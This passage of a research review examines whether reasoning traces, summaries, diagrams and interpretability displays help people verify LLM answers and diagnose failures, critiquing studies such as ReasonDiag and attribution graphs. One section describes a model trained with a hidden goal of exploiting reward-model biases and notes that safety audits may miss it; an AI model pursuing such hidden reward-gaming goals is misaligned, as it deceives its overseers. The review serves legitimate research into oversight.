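The most reliable comparison in the three experiments is between people who read summaries and people who saw only answers, because both groups were large and used the same model. People who read summaries enjoyed using GPT-5 more and trusted it modestly more, by about 0.2 on a five-point scale, but they did not solve more problems. They also spent an average of 59 minutes on the study, compared with 43 for the other group, although some of the extra time must have gone on additional rating questions after each problem.

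The drop in performance with the full trace is harder to interpret because that group used a different model. GPT-5's raw trace isn't available, so Fernandes and colleagues had to use gpt-oss-20b. Both models solved the same number of problems on their own, but they may not have been equally good at answering follow-up questions, and people could ask as many as they wanted. The full-trace group also had the extra button. Worse answers to follow-up questions, the longer text or the delay could each have lowered the scores, and the study design can't separate these effects.

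### What people thought of their own performance

All three groups greatly overestimated their scores. They estimated about eight correct answers out of ten regardless of what they were shown, even though the researchers had promised a bonus for an accurate estimate. Individual estimates barely correlated with actual scores (0.10 or below in every group).

People overestimated their scores most with the full trace, by 2.44 problems compared with 1.74 for the answer alone. The gap was larger because full-trace readers scored lower than the other groups without noticing. Their estimates were no higher than in the other groups, and their average confidence in individual answers was about the same as with the answer alone (81 on a scale from 0 to 100 for both).

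In every group, people were slightly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, by between 5 and 7 points out of 100. No display made this gap reliably larger. Fernandes and colleagues also computed a Brier score, which averages the squared distance between a person's stated confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. The averages were 0.289 for the answer alone, 0.296 for the summary and 0.342 for the full trace. Someone who left the slider at 50 for every problem would have scored 0.25, better than all three averages.

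Fernandes and colleagues suggest that people enjoyed the interaction and took that as a sign they were doing well. Their statistical model supports the idea that reasoning text increased enjoyment, which in turn led to overestimation. Trust had no clear effect of its own once the model included enjoyment, but the two were closely correlated (0.65), so their effects are hard to separate. The explanation is plausible but not well established. Summary readers did not overestimate significantly more than people who saw only the answer, so there is little extra overestimation in that group for enjoyment to explain. Participants also rated their trust and enjoyment at the end of the session, after making their estimates, so the data can't show which feeling came first.

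People's accounts of how they used the chatbot help explain the scores. Of those who read the full trace, 35.3% said they mainly took their answers from the model, compared with 27.5% of those who read the summary. A smaller share of full-trace readers described forming their own answer before comparing it with the model's (20.8%, compared with 28.6% of summary readers). About one in ten full-trace readers complained that the text was too long or confusing, and some asked the model to shorten it.

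Participants who said they planned, monitored and evaluated their own thinking while working with AI overestimated their scores slightly more than others did (a correlation of 0.18). Asking people whether they think critically is therefore not a good way to identify careful users.

*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Kosch and colleagues, 2026), an earlier workshop paper, reports preliminary results from the same experiment, so it should not count as a replication. It does show that some of the averages were sensitive to a handful of participants. When the researchers excluded them, some for giving impossible estimates, the average overestimate with the full trace fell from 3.16 to 2.44, while the numbers of problems solved barely changed.

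### A flaw in the reasoning, or one sentence about certainty

The third experiment used much easier questions. Sun and colleagues recruited 68 people, who each entered six factual questions and decided whether to accept the model's answers. Each answer came with a rationale, a short step-by-step justification. Three of the six rationales were sound and three contained a planted error. Within each set of three, one rationale ended with a sentence expressing certainty, one with a sentence expressing doubt, and one with neither. Participants were split into three groups of 22 or 23, which saw the rationales at once, after a short delay, or only when they pressed a button.

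One question was whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The correct answer, no, was shown. The sound rationale was that Miami is in Florida, on the Atlantic. The flawed one was that Miami is in California but lies on the Atlantic, so the answer is still no.

Participants accepted 94% of answers with sound rationales and 86% of answers with flawed ones. They also trusted the information less when the rationale was flawed (3.81 versus 4.09 on a five-point scale) and were less confident in their decisions. So people notice at least some errors in reasoning when they know the facts.

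Noticing an error did not necessarily lead to a better decision. In the Miami example, the answer is right with either rationale, so anyone who rejected it because of the false claim about California rejected a right answer. Some participants said that the reasoning contradicted an answer that seemed right, and that this made them warier. Their caution is understandable, since a model that puts Miami in California may be wrong about other things, but it counts as underreliance in the earlier table of four outcomes. A full test would also include wrong answers and record whether people rejected more of those.

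The sentence about certainty affected people's judgments at least as much as the error in the reasoning did. People accepted 96% of answers when the rationale ended with a confident sentence, 91% when it had no sentence about certainty and 84% when it ended with doubt. The difference between confident and doubtful wording was 12 points, compared with 8 points between sound and flawed reasoning. Trust and confidence in the decision changed in the same direction.

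This is worrying because the researchers put these sentences equally often with sound and flawed rationales, so the sentences couldn't help readers tell which rationales were sound. Several participants said they valued statements of doubt and used them to decide how far to trust the answer. In a real product, such statements might be useful if the model expressed doubt mainly when it was likely to be wrong.

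The timing of the rationale made no significant difference. With so few people in each group, the experiment would probably have missed a small effect. Every group saw a rationale, so the experiment can't establish whether showing the reasoning is better than leaving it out. Participants accepted about nine in ten answers overall, which left little room for any display to increase acceptance.

### Why the results differ

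In these experiments, people's reactions to reasoning text were a poor guide to its value. In the LSAT experiment, people who read summaries trusted the model more but did not solve more problems. Readers of R1's traces accepted most wrong answers when they felt the trace had helped them. Sun's participants responded to expressions of certainty that were unrelated to the quality of the reasoning.

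The studies found different effects on performance. R1's traces may have helped people judge exam answers, while the traces in the LSAT experiment were associated with worse results. Length alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because R1's traces were also long. The trace for the integral repeats the same symmetry argument several times and ends with remarks about formatting the output, yet the group that read such traces did no worse than the group that read none.

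The task may explain some of the difference. Palod and colleagues asked people only to judge a given answer, so the trace was useful if anything in it made that answer seem more or less likely to be correct. In the LSAT experiment, people had to produce an answer themselves. They could ignore the model, and following its reasoning left less time for their own.

How well people could do without the reasoning seems an even better explanation. In the LSAT experiment, people who saw only the model's answers solved 6.18 problems, while the model alone solved 5, so they must have corrected some of its mistakes themselves. People who saw the full trace scored closer to the model, as one would expect if more of them followed it and fewer corrected it. On the exam problems, participants who saw only the answer judged correctly just 53.1% of the time, barely better than chance. That left little accuracy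 to lose, and almost any useful clue in the trace could improve on it.

The results for the few participants who said they knew the answer to an exam problem fit this account. They did about as well with the summary as with the answer alone, but much worse with the full trace. In the LSAT results, too, the summary did no harm but the full trace did. Length may therefore matter mainly for people who could have managed without the text. Both comparisons are weak, the first because it covers so few people and the second because the models differed, so the results fit this hypothesis but don't establish it.

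Sun's questions were the easiest to check. Most Americans know that Miami is not in California, so they can spot that error without following a chain of inference. That could explain why errors had a visible effect in Sun's study, and it suggests that the result will not carry over to a faulty step in a long derivation.

A larger experiment could distinguish between these explanations. It would use one model that reveals its full trace, and show one group the trace, another a summary and a third neither. All three groups could ask questions in the same way. Participants would first attempt similar problems alone, so researchers would know who could solve them. If the account above is right, the full trace should help people who can't solve such problems and hurt those who can.

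## Do diagrams and interactive layouts help people find errors in the reasoning?

Sun's participants could spot the false claim about Miami because the rationale was only a few sentences long. In a trace of a hundred steps, a reader also has to remember what each step relied on. When Chen and colleagues gave nine experienced users a faulty trace, several complained that it was long and repetitive and that they could not connect its conclusions to their premises. Designers hope diagrams will show readers these connections. The main test of a diagram is error localisation, meaning whether readers can name the step where the reasoning goes wrong. A good display should also cause few false alarms, in which a reader reports an error in correct reasoning.

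### From trace to diagram

ReasonDiag sorts the sentences of a reasoning trace by role, links each one to its premises, and checks them with web searches and the logic solver Z3 before it draws anything. GPT-5 does most of this work, including writing the formulas for Z3 and setting aside remarks that make no checkable claim, such as "This seems reasonable". The links between the remaining steps form what Chen and colleagues call a premise tree. Loki, a fact-checking program, runs the web searches and sorts the results by whether they support the step, contradict it or are irrelevant. If the sources conflict or the search finds none, ReasonDiag marks the step as an error.

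In the warehouse problem, Z3 will catch the error only if GPT-5 links step 4 to step 3. Step 4, "4 − 1 = 3", is correct as arithmetic and wrong only because it ignores the borrow in step 3. If GPT-5 lists step 3 as a premise, the formulas will subtract 1 for the borrow and 1 for the digit below. The result is 2, not 3, so Z3 will reject the step. If GPT-5 misses the link, Z3 will receive only 4 − 1 = 3 and accept it. Chen and colleagues took their method of finding premises from earlier research, where it found 90% of the premises, so some links are likely to be missing.

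ReasonDiag then draws the result in two ways. An arc diagram puts all the steps in order on one horizontal line. Red arcs lead forward from suspect steps, and grey arcs run back from expressions of doubt to the steps they refer to. A node-link view groups the steps into sections with short summaries and joins premises to conclusions with lines. Larger circles mark the more influential steps. When the user clicks a red step, a window shows why the checker flagged it, with the search results for a suspected factual error or the premises for a suspected logical one. The original text stays visible in a third panel.

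ReTrace, the viewer by Felder and colleagues, has no checker. Its labelling model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, only groups and summarises the steps, so the reader has to look for errors unaided. In both tools, the labelling model can also add errors.

### How often are the red marks right?

Chen and colleagues tested their checker on 13 traces from DeltaBench, a collection of long traces with known errors. A pool of ten annotators, including one of the researchers, decided which of the 1,171 checkable sentences were wrong. The table compares the checker with a much simpler method, in which GPT-5 answers yes or no to whether each sentence contains an error. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are wrong, recall is the share of wrong sentences that get flagged, and F1 combines the two into a score from 0 to 1.

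| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonDiag | 0.306 | 0.801 | 0.386 |
| GPT-5 with a yes-or-no prompt | 0.432 | 0.658 | 0.470 |

On average, ReasonDiag caught four in five wrong steps in a trace, but about seven in ten of the steps it marked red were correct. The simple prompt missed more errors but had a better overall score.

The averages obscure ReasonDiag's low precision on long traces, where people most need a diagram. On the five of the 13 traces with more than 100 checkable sentences, its precision averaged only 0.11, compared with about 0.4 on the shorter ones. Someone who checks nine red steps in these long traces will find about one real error. The simple prompt's precision fell less, from about 0.5 to 0.3.

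Across all 13 traces, 44% of the mistaken flags had spread from an earlier step. For example, one trace included the true statement that any sum of consecutive integers can be written as a difference of two triangular numbers. The web search returned a related claim about something else, which Loki treated as a refutation, and 18 steps in a row turned red as a result. Another red run in the same trace was 98 steps long.

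Chen and colleagues chose high recall over precision. They argue that a missed error sends the reader back to the whole text, while a mistaken flag only requires checking a much smaller set of steps. But the set isn't always much smaller. The trace with the triangular numbers had 150 checkable sentences, and the two red runs alone covered 116 steps. They also argue, more convincingly, that because the flags in a run are connected, a reader can follow them back to the first one and dismiss the whole run at once. This only works if the reader can tell that the first flag is mistaken, which in this case takes some mathematics.

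### What sixteen users made of ReasonDiag

Sixteen people at a university, most of whom used reasoning models nearly every day, tried ReasonDiag in online sessions of about 50 minutes. After a tutorial, they worked through two faulty traces while thinking aloud.

One of them, a mathematics student, had the 97-step trace with the borrowing mistake. She filtered the diagram for the final answer, saw its red outline and followed the red lines back to the subtraction. She then compared that step with its premises and saw what the model had left out.

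The other trace, by DeepSeek-R1, was about how many at-bats the New York Yankees player with the most walks in 1977 had that season. A doctoral student in machine learning noticed that a statistic first appeared with "I'm not sure" and was later used as an established fact, without new evidence. He also saw that the trace gathered facts about another candidate, Roy White, and then dropped him without making the comparison. The links between distant steps probably helped him notice both problems, since the relevant sentences were far apart in the text.

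Participants rated ReasonDiag at 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps and 6.00 for judging whether the solution was correct. They were less sure that the overview made clear how errors spread (5.44). One said that with many crossing lines "it becomes impossible to tell which node connects to which". Another said that finding the cause of an error still took a fair amount of reasoning. Factual errors were easier to explain because people could often settle them at once from the search results, while logical errors required them to rebuild the argument themselves. Some also wanted to correct faulty steps in the diagram.

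Chen and colleagues conclude that ReasonDiag helps people find and diagnose errors better than plain text alone. The interviews can't support this comparison because no group worked with plain text. They also collected ratings instead of counting the errors people found or missed, and higher ratings don't necessarily mean that people find more errors. In the food experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, users of the higher-rated version missed more errors. The two cases show that some people can use the diagram to find a real error in a long trace, but not how often this happens or how long the same people would have needed with the text.

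### The same solutions as text and as a graph

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, did include a plain-text group. They had 125 undergraduates at two American universities check solutions to primary-school word problems. Each student saw ten solutions, all in one of four formats:

- Plain text showed the problem, the steps as paragraphs and the answer.
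- Interactive text showed one highlighted step at a time, with buttons for moving forwards and backwards.
- Interactive code showed the steps as lines of simplified program code, with a panel that kept track of the variables.
- An interactive graph showed the quantities as nodes and the operations between them as lines, running from left to right.

One problem is to find the area in square feet of a bathroom that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. In a graph of the correct solution, the nodes for the number of tiles and the tile size lead to a width of 5 feet, similar nodes lead to a length of 10 feet, and the width and length lead to an area of 50 square feet. If the solution left out the conversion from inches to feet, the reader would find a width of 60 in a single node, next to the numbers that produced it.

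To keep the content the same across formats, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet break each solution into labelled facts, formulas, calculations and results. A model then put these parts into a fixed template for each format. The errors came from an existing dataset and were of nine types, including wrong calculations, missing steps and wrong units. Each student saw one error of each type and one correct solution. For every solution they rejected, they had to name the wrong step.

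| | Plain text | Interactive text | Interactive code | Interactive graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73.5% | 80.6% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| Wrong step named correctly | 66.1% | 79.3% | 80.1% | 85.2% |
| Seconds per solution | 64.7 | 59.5 | 60.1 | 57.9 |

People were significantly better at judging solutions and naming the wrong step with each of the three interactive formats than with plain text. The differences in time were small and could be due to chance.

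The first row is hard to interpret because a student who rejected everything would have scored 90%, higher than any of the four groups' averages. The graph might have helped students see errors or just made them more suspicious.

Students with the graph rejected a larger share of the wrong solutions than students with plain text, however each group judged the one correct solution. The plain-text group scored 73.5% overall, so it rejected at most 82% of the wrong solutions, a figure that assumes every student also rejected the correct one. The graph group rejected at least 84%, which assumes that every student accepted the correct one. But with only one correct solution per student, we can't estimate well how often each group rejected correct solutions, so we can't calculate how well each group told right from wrong.

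The localisation scores are better evidence. The solutions had between four and seven steps, so a suspicious student who rejected every solution and guessed which step was wrong would be right at most about a quarter of the time. Greater suspicion can't explain a rise from 66% to 85%, so students with the graph must have found more of the errors.

Zhou and colleagues could have avoided the uneven mix by giving each student five of the nine error types and five correct solutions. They say a balanced set would have needed 18 solutions per student, which would have been tiring, but it would have needed that many only if every student had to see all nine error types.

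The published statistics also contain a mistake. Zhou and colleagues used a Kruskal–Wallis test, which checks whether several groups differ, and they report exactly the same result (H = 13.12, p = 0.004) for correct judgements, localisation and time. Three measures this different are very unlikely to agree to two decimal places, so at least two of the results are probably copying errors. The result for time looks especially doubtful because the averages differ by at most seven seconds, while the standard deviations are around 40 seconds. The separate tests comparing each interactive format with plain text don't repeat the same values. In these tests, the graph differs clearly from plain text in both correct judgements (p = 0.003) and localisation (p < 0.001), while interactive text only just passes the usual significance threshold in both.

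Even if the numbers are right, they don't show that the graph itself helped. Unlike the plain text, all three interactive formats put the problem beside the solution, added a short summary of the key quantities and gave each quantity its own colour throughout. Interactive text, which has no diagram, gained 7 points in correct judgements and 13 in localisation. The graph gained more (12 and 19 points), but the three interactive formats did not differ significantly from one another. A fair test of the graph would give the plain text the same summary and colours.

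These students had also all taken mathematics beyond school level and could easily have solved the problems themselves, so the display only had to help them compare each step with a calculation they could do in their heads. Palod and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately chose readers who could not solve the problems.

### Six ways of writing out the reasoning

Lim and colleagues seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. They compared six formats for GPT-5's reasoning and found that plain step-by-step text worked best. They recruited 50 participants through announcements in university classes and showed them arithmetic problems, logic puzzles or factual questions that required combining several facts.

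The formats came from prompting the model to answer directly, reason step by step, reason several times and take a majority vote, make a plan and then carry it out, split the problem into sub-questions, or fill in a general template for that type of problem. The researchers used only problems that GPT-5 got right in all six formats, then inserted one error into some of the traces. Participants had to name the wrong step or say there was no error.

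In the table, "Noticed" means that participants either named a step or said they could not determine where the error was. The next column covers only the faulty traces in which they named a step. The counts for the majority vote are larger because participants judged more than one line of reasoning.

| | Errors noticed | Correct step named | False alarms | Chosen as most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
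| Step by step | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 11 of 50 |
| Sub-questions | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 11 of 50 |
| Majority vote | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 0 of 50 |
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 3 of 50 |
| Plan first | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 13 of 50 |
| Template | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 7 of 50 |

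People noticed more than nine in ten errors in every format. False alarms varied more, but the difference between two in 26 for step-by-step text and five in 26 for plans could easily be chance (exact test, p = 0.42). On d', which combines errors noticed and false alarms, step-by-step text scored about 2.8 and the direct answer 2.9, so the data give no reason to think that step-by-step text was best for detecting errors.

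People were, however, better at locating the error with step-by-step text, where they identified the faulty step in 21 of 22 cases, than with plans, where they did so in 12 of 21. This difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.004), though these two formats were chosen for comparison after the results were known. Structure itself doesn't seem to be the problem, because people did nearly as well with sub-questions as with step-by-step text.

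The errors may also have been harder in some formats than in others. Participants who named the correct step then had to say what kind of error it was. With step-by-step text, 10 of 21 answered correctly, but with plans none of 12 did. This suggests that something about the errors planted in the plans was confusing, apart from the layout. The mix of tasks also differed, because the researchers planted errors in the factual questions for only two formats, sub-questions and templates.

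Each participant also judged the same problem in all six formats, in random order. Having the same people use every format makes the comparison fairer, but most of them would know how the solution should go by the third or fourth version, whereas a user normally sees only one. This probably explains why they noticed nearly all the errors.

Lim and colleagues stress that people preferred formats that served them less well, but the gap in overall preference between plans and step-by-step text is only two people. When asked which format made it easiest to see where the reasoning went wrong, most people who named a format chose sub-questions (13) or step-by-step text (10), the two best formats for locating errors. Participants therefore judged fairly well which formats helped them locate errors. They were worse at judging false alarms, because sub-questions had the highest false alarm rate.

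A separate task tested whether structure helps people see which steps matter. Participants chose the step that led most directly to the answer. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement with each other was 0.30 for step-by-step text, 0.26 for plans, 0.19 for sub-questions and 0.11 for templates. Headings and plans apparently did not make the decisive step more obvious, although these scores measure only whether people agreed, not whether they chose the correct step.

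### Understanding a trace without finding errors in it

Felder and colleagues used complete traces from DeepSeek-R1, rather than the handful of steps in the two experiments above. Each of the 18 participants saw three traces, one as raw text, one as a timeline and one as nested boxes. The problems were a logic puzzle, a question about dates in a historical passage, and an arithmetic problem: Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, so how many did she sell altogether?

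| | Raw text | Timeline | Nested boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of participants' summaries, from 0 to 2 (median) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Workload, lower is better (median) | 20.5 | 15.0 | 12.5 |
| Ease of the task, from 1 to 7 (median) | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Correct judgements of the model's answer | 17 of 18 | 16 of 18 | 17 of 18 |

People wrote better summaries of the model's strategy with the two layouts than with the raw text, and they found the work easier. One participant compared the raw text to a book without chapters, and only one of the 18 preferred raw text to the layouts.

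The layouts also helped people see how much of the reasoning was rechecking. In the trace about the historical passage, 88% of the steps were verification or refinement, and several participants were surprised by how often the model repeated itself. Participants' estimates of the share of rechecking were typically off by about 15 percentage points with the raw text, compared with less than one point with either layout. Both layouts print the share on the screen, so the accurate estimates are unsurprising, but the errors with the raw text show that people can't easily judge the share by reading.

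The layouts didn't help people judge the answer, because they were already right 17 times out of 18 with the raw text. People can add 48 and 24 without reading a trace. With harder problems, understanding the model's strategy better might help people find errors, or it might just make them feel that they understand. Some participants said that the layouts made them more confident, and the median rating for the soundness of the reasoning was 5 out of 5 with nested boxes and 4 with raw text, although the reasoning was the same. When the model is wrong, a display that makes its reasoning seem sounder could do harm.

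The layouts had mixed results when people were asked to find the step at which the model became confident of its answer. With nested boxes, 13 of 18 people succeeded, compared with 11 using raw text and 8 using the timeline. This was the closest the experiment came to a localisation task.

### Why the results seem to conflict

Zhou and colleagues found that plain text was worst for locating errors, while Lim and colleagues found that it was best. However, the two studies changed different things. Zhou and colleagues presented the same reasoning in different ways and varied how people moved through it. Lim and colleagues kept the presentation static but prompted the model in different ways to change the reasoning text itself, so their plans and templates contain sentences that the step-by-step version does not.

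Extra sentences could well make errors harder to locate. Suppose a solution to the warehouse problem begins with a plan to subtract column by column, and the plan wrongly says there is no need to borrow. The calculation below follows the plan and goes wrong. A reader could reasonably name the line of the plan or the line of the calculation, but only one will count as correct. A longer text also has more places where a reader might suspect an error, which might explain the extra false alarms. This is a guess, because Lim and colleagues did not test it, though they acknowledge that length and wording may account for some of the differences.

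The two results are therefore compatible. When a short solution has only one wrong step, it may help to show the problem beside it, colour the quantities and let the reader go through it step by step. Asking the model to add a plan or a template may not help, and could distract the reader. The interactive text in the first study and the step-by-step text in the second have quite similar content, since both present a short list of steps with nothing added.

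The localisation rates are not directly comparable across the studies. Readers of plain text scored 66% in one and 95% in the other, but the second figure leaves out errors where the reader did not name a step. Including them lowers it to 21 of 24, or 88%. The rest of the gap could come from differences in the tasks or errors, or from the repeated exposure to the same problem.

### Long traces with the model's own errors

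Both experiments used short solutions with planted errors. The solutions had four to seven steps in one experiment and about four on average in the other, while traces in DeltaBench often have more than 100. The graph's success is the result least likely to hold for traces that long. Felder and colleagues tried a node-link diagram in a pilot study with four experts and dropped it because the lines crossed in dense traces and people had to search for the next step. The complaint about crossing lines in ReasonDiag is further evidence of this problem. Timelines and nested boxes avoid crossing lines by leaving out the links between premises and conclusions, which readers need to trace an error to its source.

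Long traces also contain errors that the model later corrects, which the short solutions did not. The mathematics student who used ReasonDiag noticed steps that the checker had marked as wrong but that had no long red arcs leading from them. The model had made a mistake, reached an impossible digit, expressed doubt and then recalculated to fix it. Searching for every wrong step wastes time on such errors, which don't matter to someone deciding whether to accept the answer. Unlike plain red highlighting, ReasonDiag's arcs and outlines are designed to show which errors affect the answer, but they depend on the links that GPT-5 supplies.

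No study described here has compared a diagram with plain text on long traces that contain the model's own errors. Chen and colleagues used such traces without a comparison group. Felder and colleagues included a comparison group, but almost everyone could check their problems without help. Palod and colleagues used R1's own errors on hard problems, but showed no diagrams and did not ask people to find the wrong step. So far, the evidence for diagrams of long traces consists of better summaries, lower effort and favourable ratings.

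When an automatic checker marks the errors, the comparison should include a group that sees the same red marks on plain text. Otherwise, a good result for ReasonDiag could come entirely from the marks. The simple yes-or-no prompt could supply a second set of marks, with fewer false flags but more missed errors. Comparing the two sets would show whether false flags or missed errors hurt readers' performance more.

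## Do displays of a model's internals help experts find out how it fails?

A good diagram can help a reader find the line "4 − 1 = 3" in the warehouse problem, but it can't show why the model dropped the borrow or whether it will do the same with other numbers. These questions about a failure mode come mostly from researchers and developers, who can retrain the model or warn its users. They know more about models than most participants in the experiments so far, and they sometimes have access to the numbers inside the model, which internals displays make readable.

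### Splitting the activity into features

Displaying a model's internals as neurons, the individual units that make up each layer, works badly because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. According to *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), one likely reason is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many of them.

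A sparse autoencoder is a separate, simple network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It rewrites the model's activity as a set of features, most of them inactive at any moment, and then tries to rebuild the original activity from the features alone:

f = g(Ex)

x̂ = Df

Here x is the list of numbers for one token at one layer, and f is the list of feature activities. E and D are tables of weights that the autoencoder learns, and g sets weak signals to zero. Training reduces the squared difference between x and its reconstruction x̂, plus a penalty that grows as more features become active. This penalty keeps the autoencoder from spreading one concept over hundreds of features.

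Researchers name features by looking at the texts in which they are strongly active. A display can then list the most active features beside each token, with their labels and a few example passages. One model, for example, has a feature labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". Each label is a summary of some examples, written by a person or another model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) call their own labels in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* very rough and say that they miss considerable detail.

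### From features to an attribution graph

A list of active features does not show which of them affected the answer. To trace those effects, Ameisen, Lindsey and their colleagues at Anthropic built attribution graphs using a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the autoencoder. Its features can stand in for the model's neurons because they predict the output of neurons in the same layer and later ones, rather than rebuilding the activity at one layer. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, has 30 million features.

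Each arrow in the graph is a product of two numbers:

contribution of s to t = activity of feature s × weight from s to t

The input to a feature is the sum of the values on the arrows that reach it, and each value is the sending feature's activity multiplied by the arrow's weight. Suppose that, in the warehouse problem, a "4 − 1" feature has an activity of 2 and a weight of 1.5 to a "say 3" feature, while a "borrow pending" feature has an activity of 1 and a weight of −2 to the same feature. The arrows carry 3 and −2, so "say 3" receives 1 and there is still some support for the wrong digit.

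Real graphs are far larger. Around a hundred features are active for each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A pruning program keeps only the nodes and arrows that most influence the output. It typically removes nine in ten nodes and loses a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explains, but still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. The researchers then group related features by hand. In a prompt about an acronym, for example, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. The researchers merged them into one box because all that mattered in that prompt was that the word starts with D. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. The diagrams in their papers, with perhaps a dozen labelled boxes, therefore show the result of an analysis that someone has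 already done.

These graphs describe a stand-in for the model. For a small research model, the largest transcoder matched the model's predicted next token on only 50% of a set of test prompts that excluded the easiest ones. For a graph of a single prompt, the researchers add "error nodes" that make the output match exactly, but the stand-in may still reach that output by a different mechanism. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so a graph of the subtraction could show that information about the borrow never reached the last digit, but not why.

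For these reasons, the researchers treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it on the original model. They turn a group of features up or down, run the model again and check whether the output changes as they would expect from the graph.

### Why a familiar name led to a false citation

One of the graphs concerns a common failure, giving a false reference. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who helped create the graphs, the model said it could not confidently name one. The answers alone don't explain why the model guessed for Karpathy but declined for Batson.

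In Lindsey and colleagues' explanation, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default in any conversation with a user, and a second group, for unfamiliar names, strengthens it. When the model recognises a name, "known entity" and "known answer" features become active and suppress both groups. This lets the model answer when someone asks which sport Michael Jordan plays. Several of the same features were active for Karpathy's name, but more weakly than for Jordan's, and the model had no paper of his to offer. Recognising the name was apparently enough to weaken the default refusal, and the model then made a plausible guess.

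The researchers checked this by turning the "known" features down. The "can't answer" features became more active, and eventually the model declined to answer. They also tested an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin. The model normally declined to answer when asked which sport he plays, but with the "known answer" features turned up, it named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. However, the changes had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, and turning up the "unfamiliar name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

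The case study of a false citation suggests that the model invents papers for people whose names it recognizes but whose papers it can't recall. A reasoning trace or a summary would be unlikely to reveal this possible failure mode. Anyone can test the guess in a chat window by asking about a few hundred people and comparing the rates of false citations for familiar and unfamiliar names. The case study covers only one false citation, so it can't establish how often this mechanism causes them.

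### One behaviour with two causes

Lindsey and colleagues also drew graphs for a model that Marks and colleagues had trained to have a hidden goal. The goal was to get high scores from reward models by exploiting their known biases. Reward models are programs that score a language model's output during training. One supposed bias was toward recipes with chocolate, and the model answered "Chocolate" when asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup.

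In the graph, ordinary cooking features, such as those for herbs, supported the word "chocolate" more strongly than did the features for reward-model biases, which were tied to the hidden goal. This suggests that training had also built a direct habit of mentioning chocolate whenever food came up. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables". When writing poems, the model tended to add an unrequested verse about the poem itself, and suppressing the bias features cut the probability of that verse from about 48% to 12%.

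Knowing that the chocolate had two causes would help a developer repair the model. But the researchers knew about the hidden goal before they started, and they picked out the bias features partly by looking for ones that responded to texts about it. So the graphs helped explain a failure that someone had already found, which is easier than finding an unknown one.

### How often do the graphs help?

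Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say the number is hard to state precisely, and it is based on their own judgement of their tool. They add that the published cases are successes and that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. A developer who has to explain a particular failure can't switch to an easier prompt, so on this estimate the graphs will usually not provide an explanation.

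When a graph does work, it is quick by research standards. A trained person can spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and see the overall picture within one to two hours, although testing it can take longer. The researchers also report that many of the mechanisms surprised them. This matters because people can use simpler tools to test a mechanism they can guess in advance. But the researchers had not written down their guesses beforehand, so this too is an impression.

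They write that a safety audit might "get lucky", but that the present method would very likely miss the computation that mattered. An audit that finds nothing is therefore only weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Outsiders can now look for themselves, at least with models whose weights are public. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes a library that generates graphs for several of these models, and a website called Neuronpedia displays the graphs.

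### Planted faults in image classifiers

Nobody knows in advance which mechanism a model uses, so a published graph can't be checked against a known answer. Researchers can instead plant a fault in a model, give people a display of the model and record whether they find the fault. The early tests of this kind used image classifiers and mostly simpler displays, such as heat maps that mark the parts of a picture that most influenced the prediction.

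In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), 54 people acted as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with a model's predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. With three kinds of heat map, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for sound models and 1, 2 and 1 for models trained on wrongly labelled pictures. However, people rejected these last models overwhelmingly because of their predictions and made little use of the heat maps.

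The more telling fault was that one model had learned to rely on the background. Much of the emphasis in the heat maps was there, and most participants said that the maps did not highlight the part of the picture they expected. But participants were unsure what to conclude from this. The median ratings were 2, 2 and 3, the ratings varied widely, and some people still recommended the model.

A larger experiment asked whether it helps to know what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated dog-breed classifiers in the same way. The faulty ones relied on a spurious cue, such as a tag in the picture, that has no real connection with the breed. Researchers told one group about possible cues of this kind and told the other nothing. Participants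 saw a heat map, scores for how much the prediction depended on named concepts, the training pictures with the most influence, or only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings:

| | Sound model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
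| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

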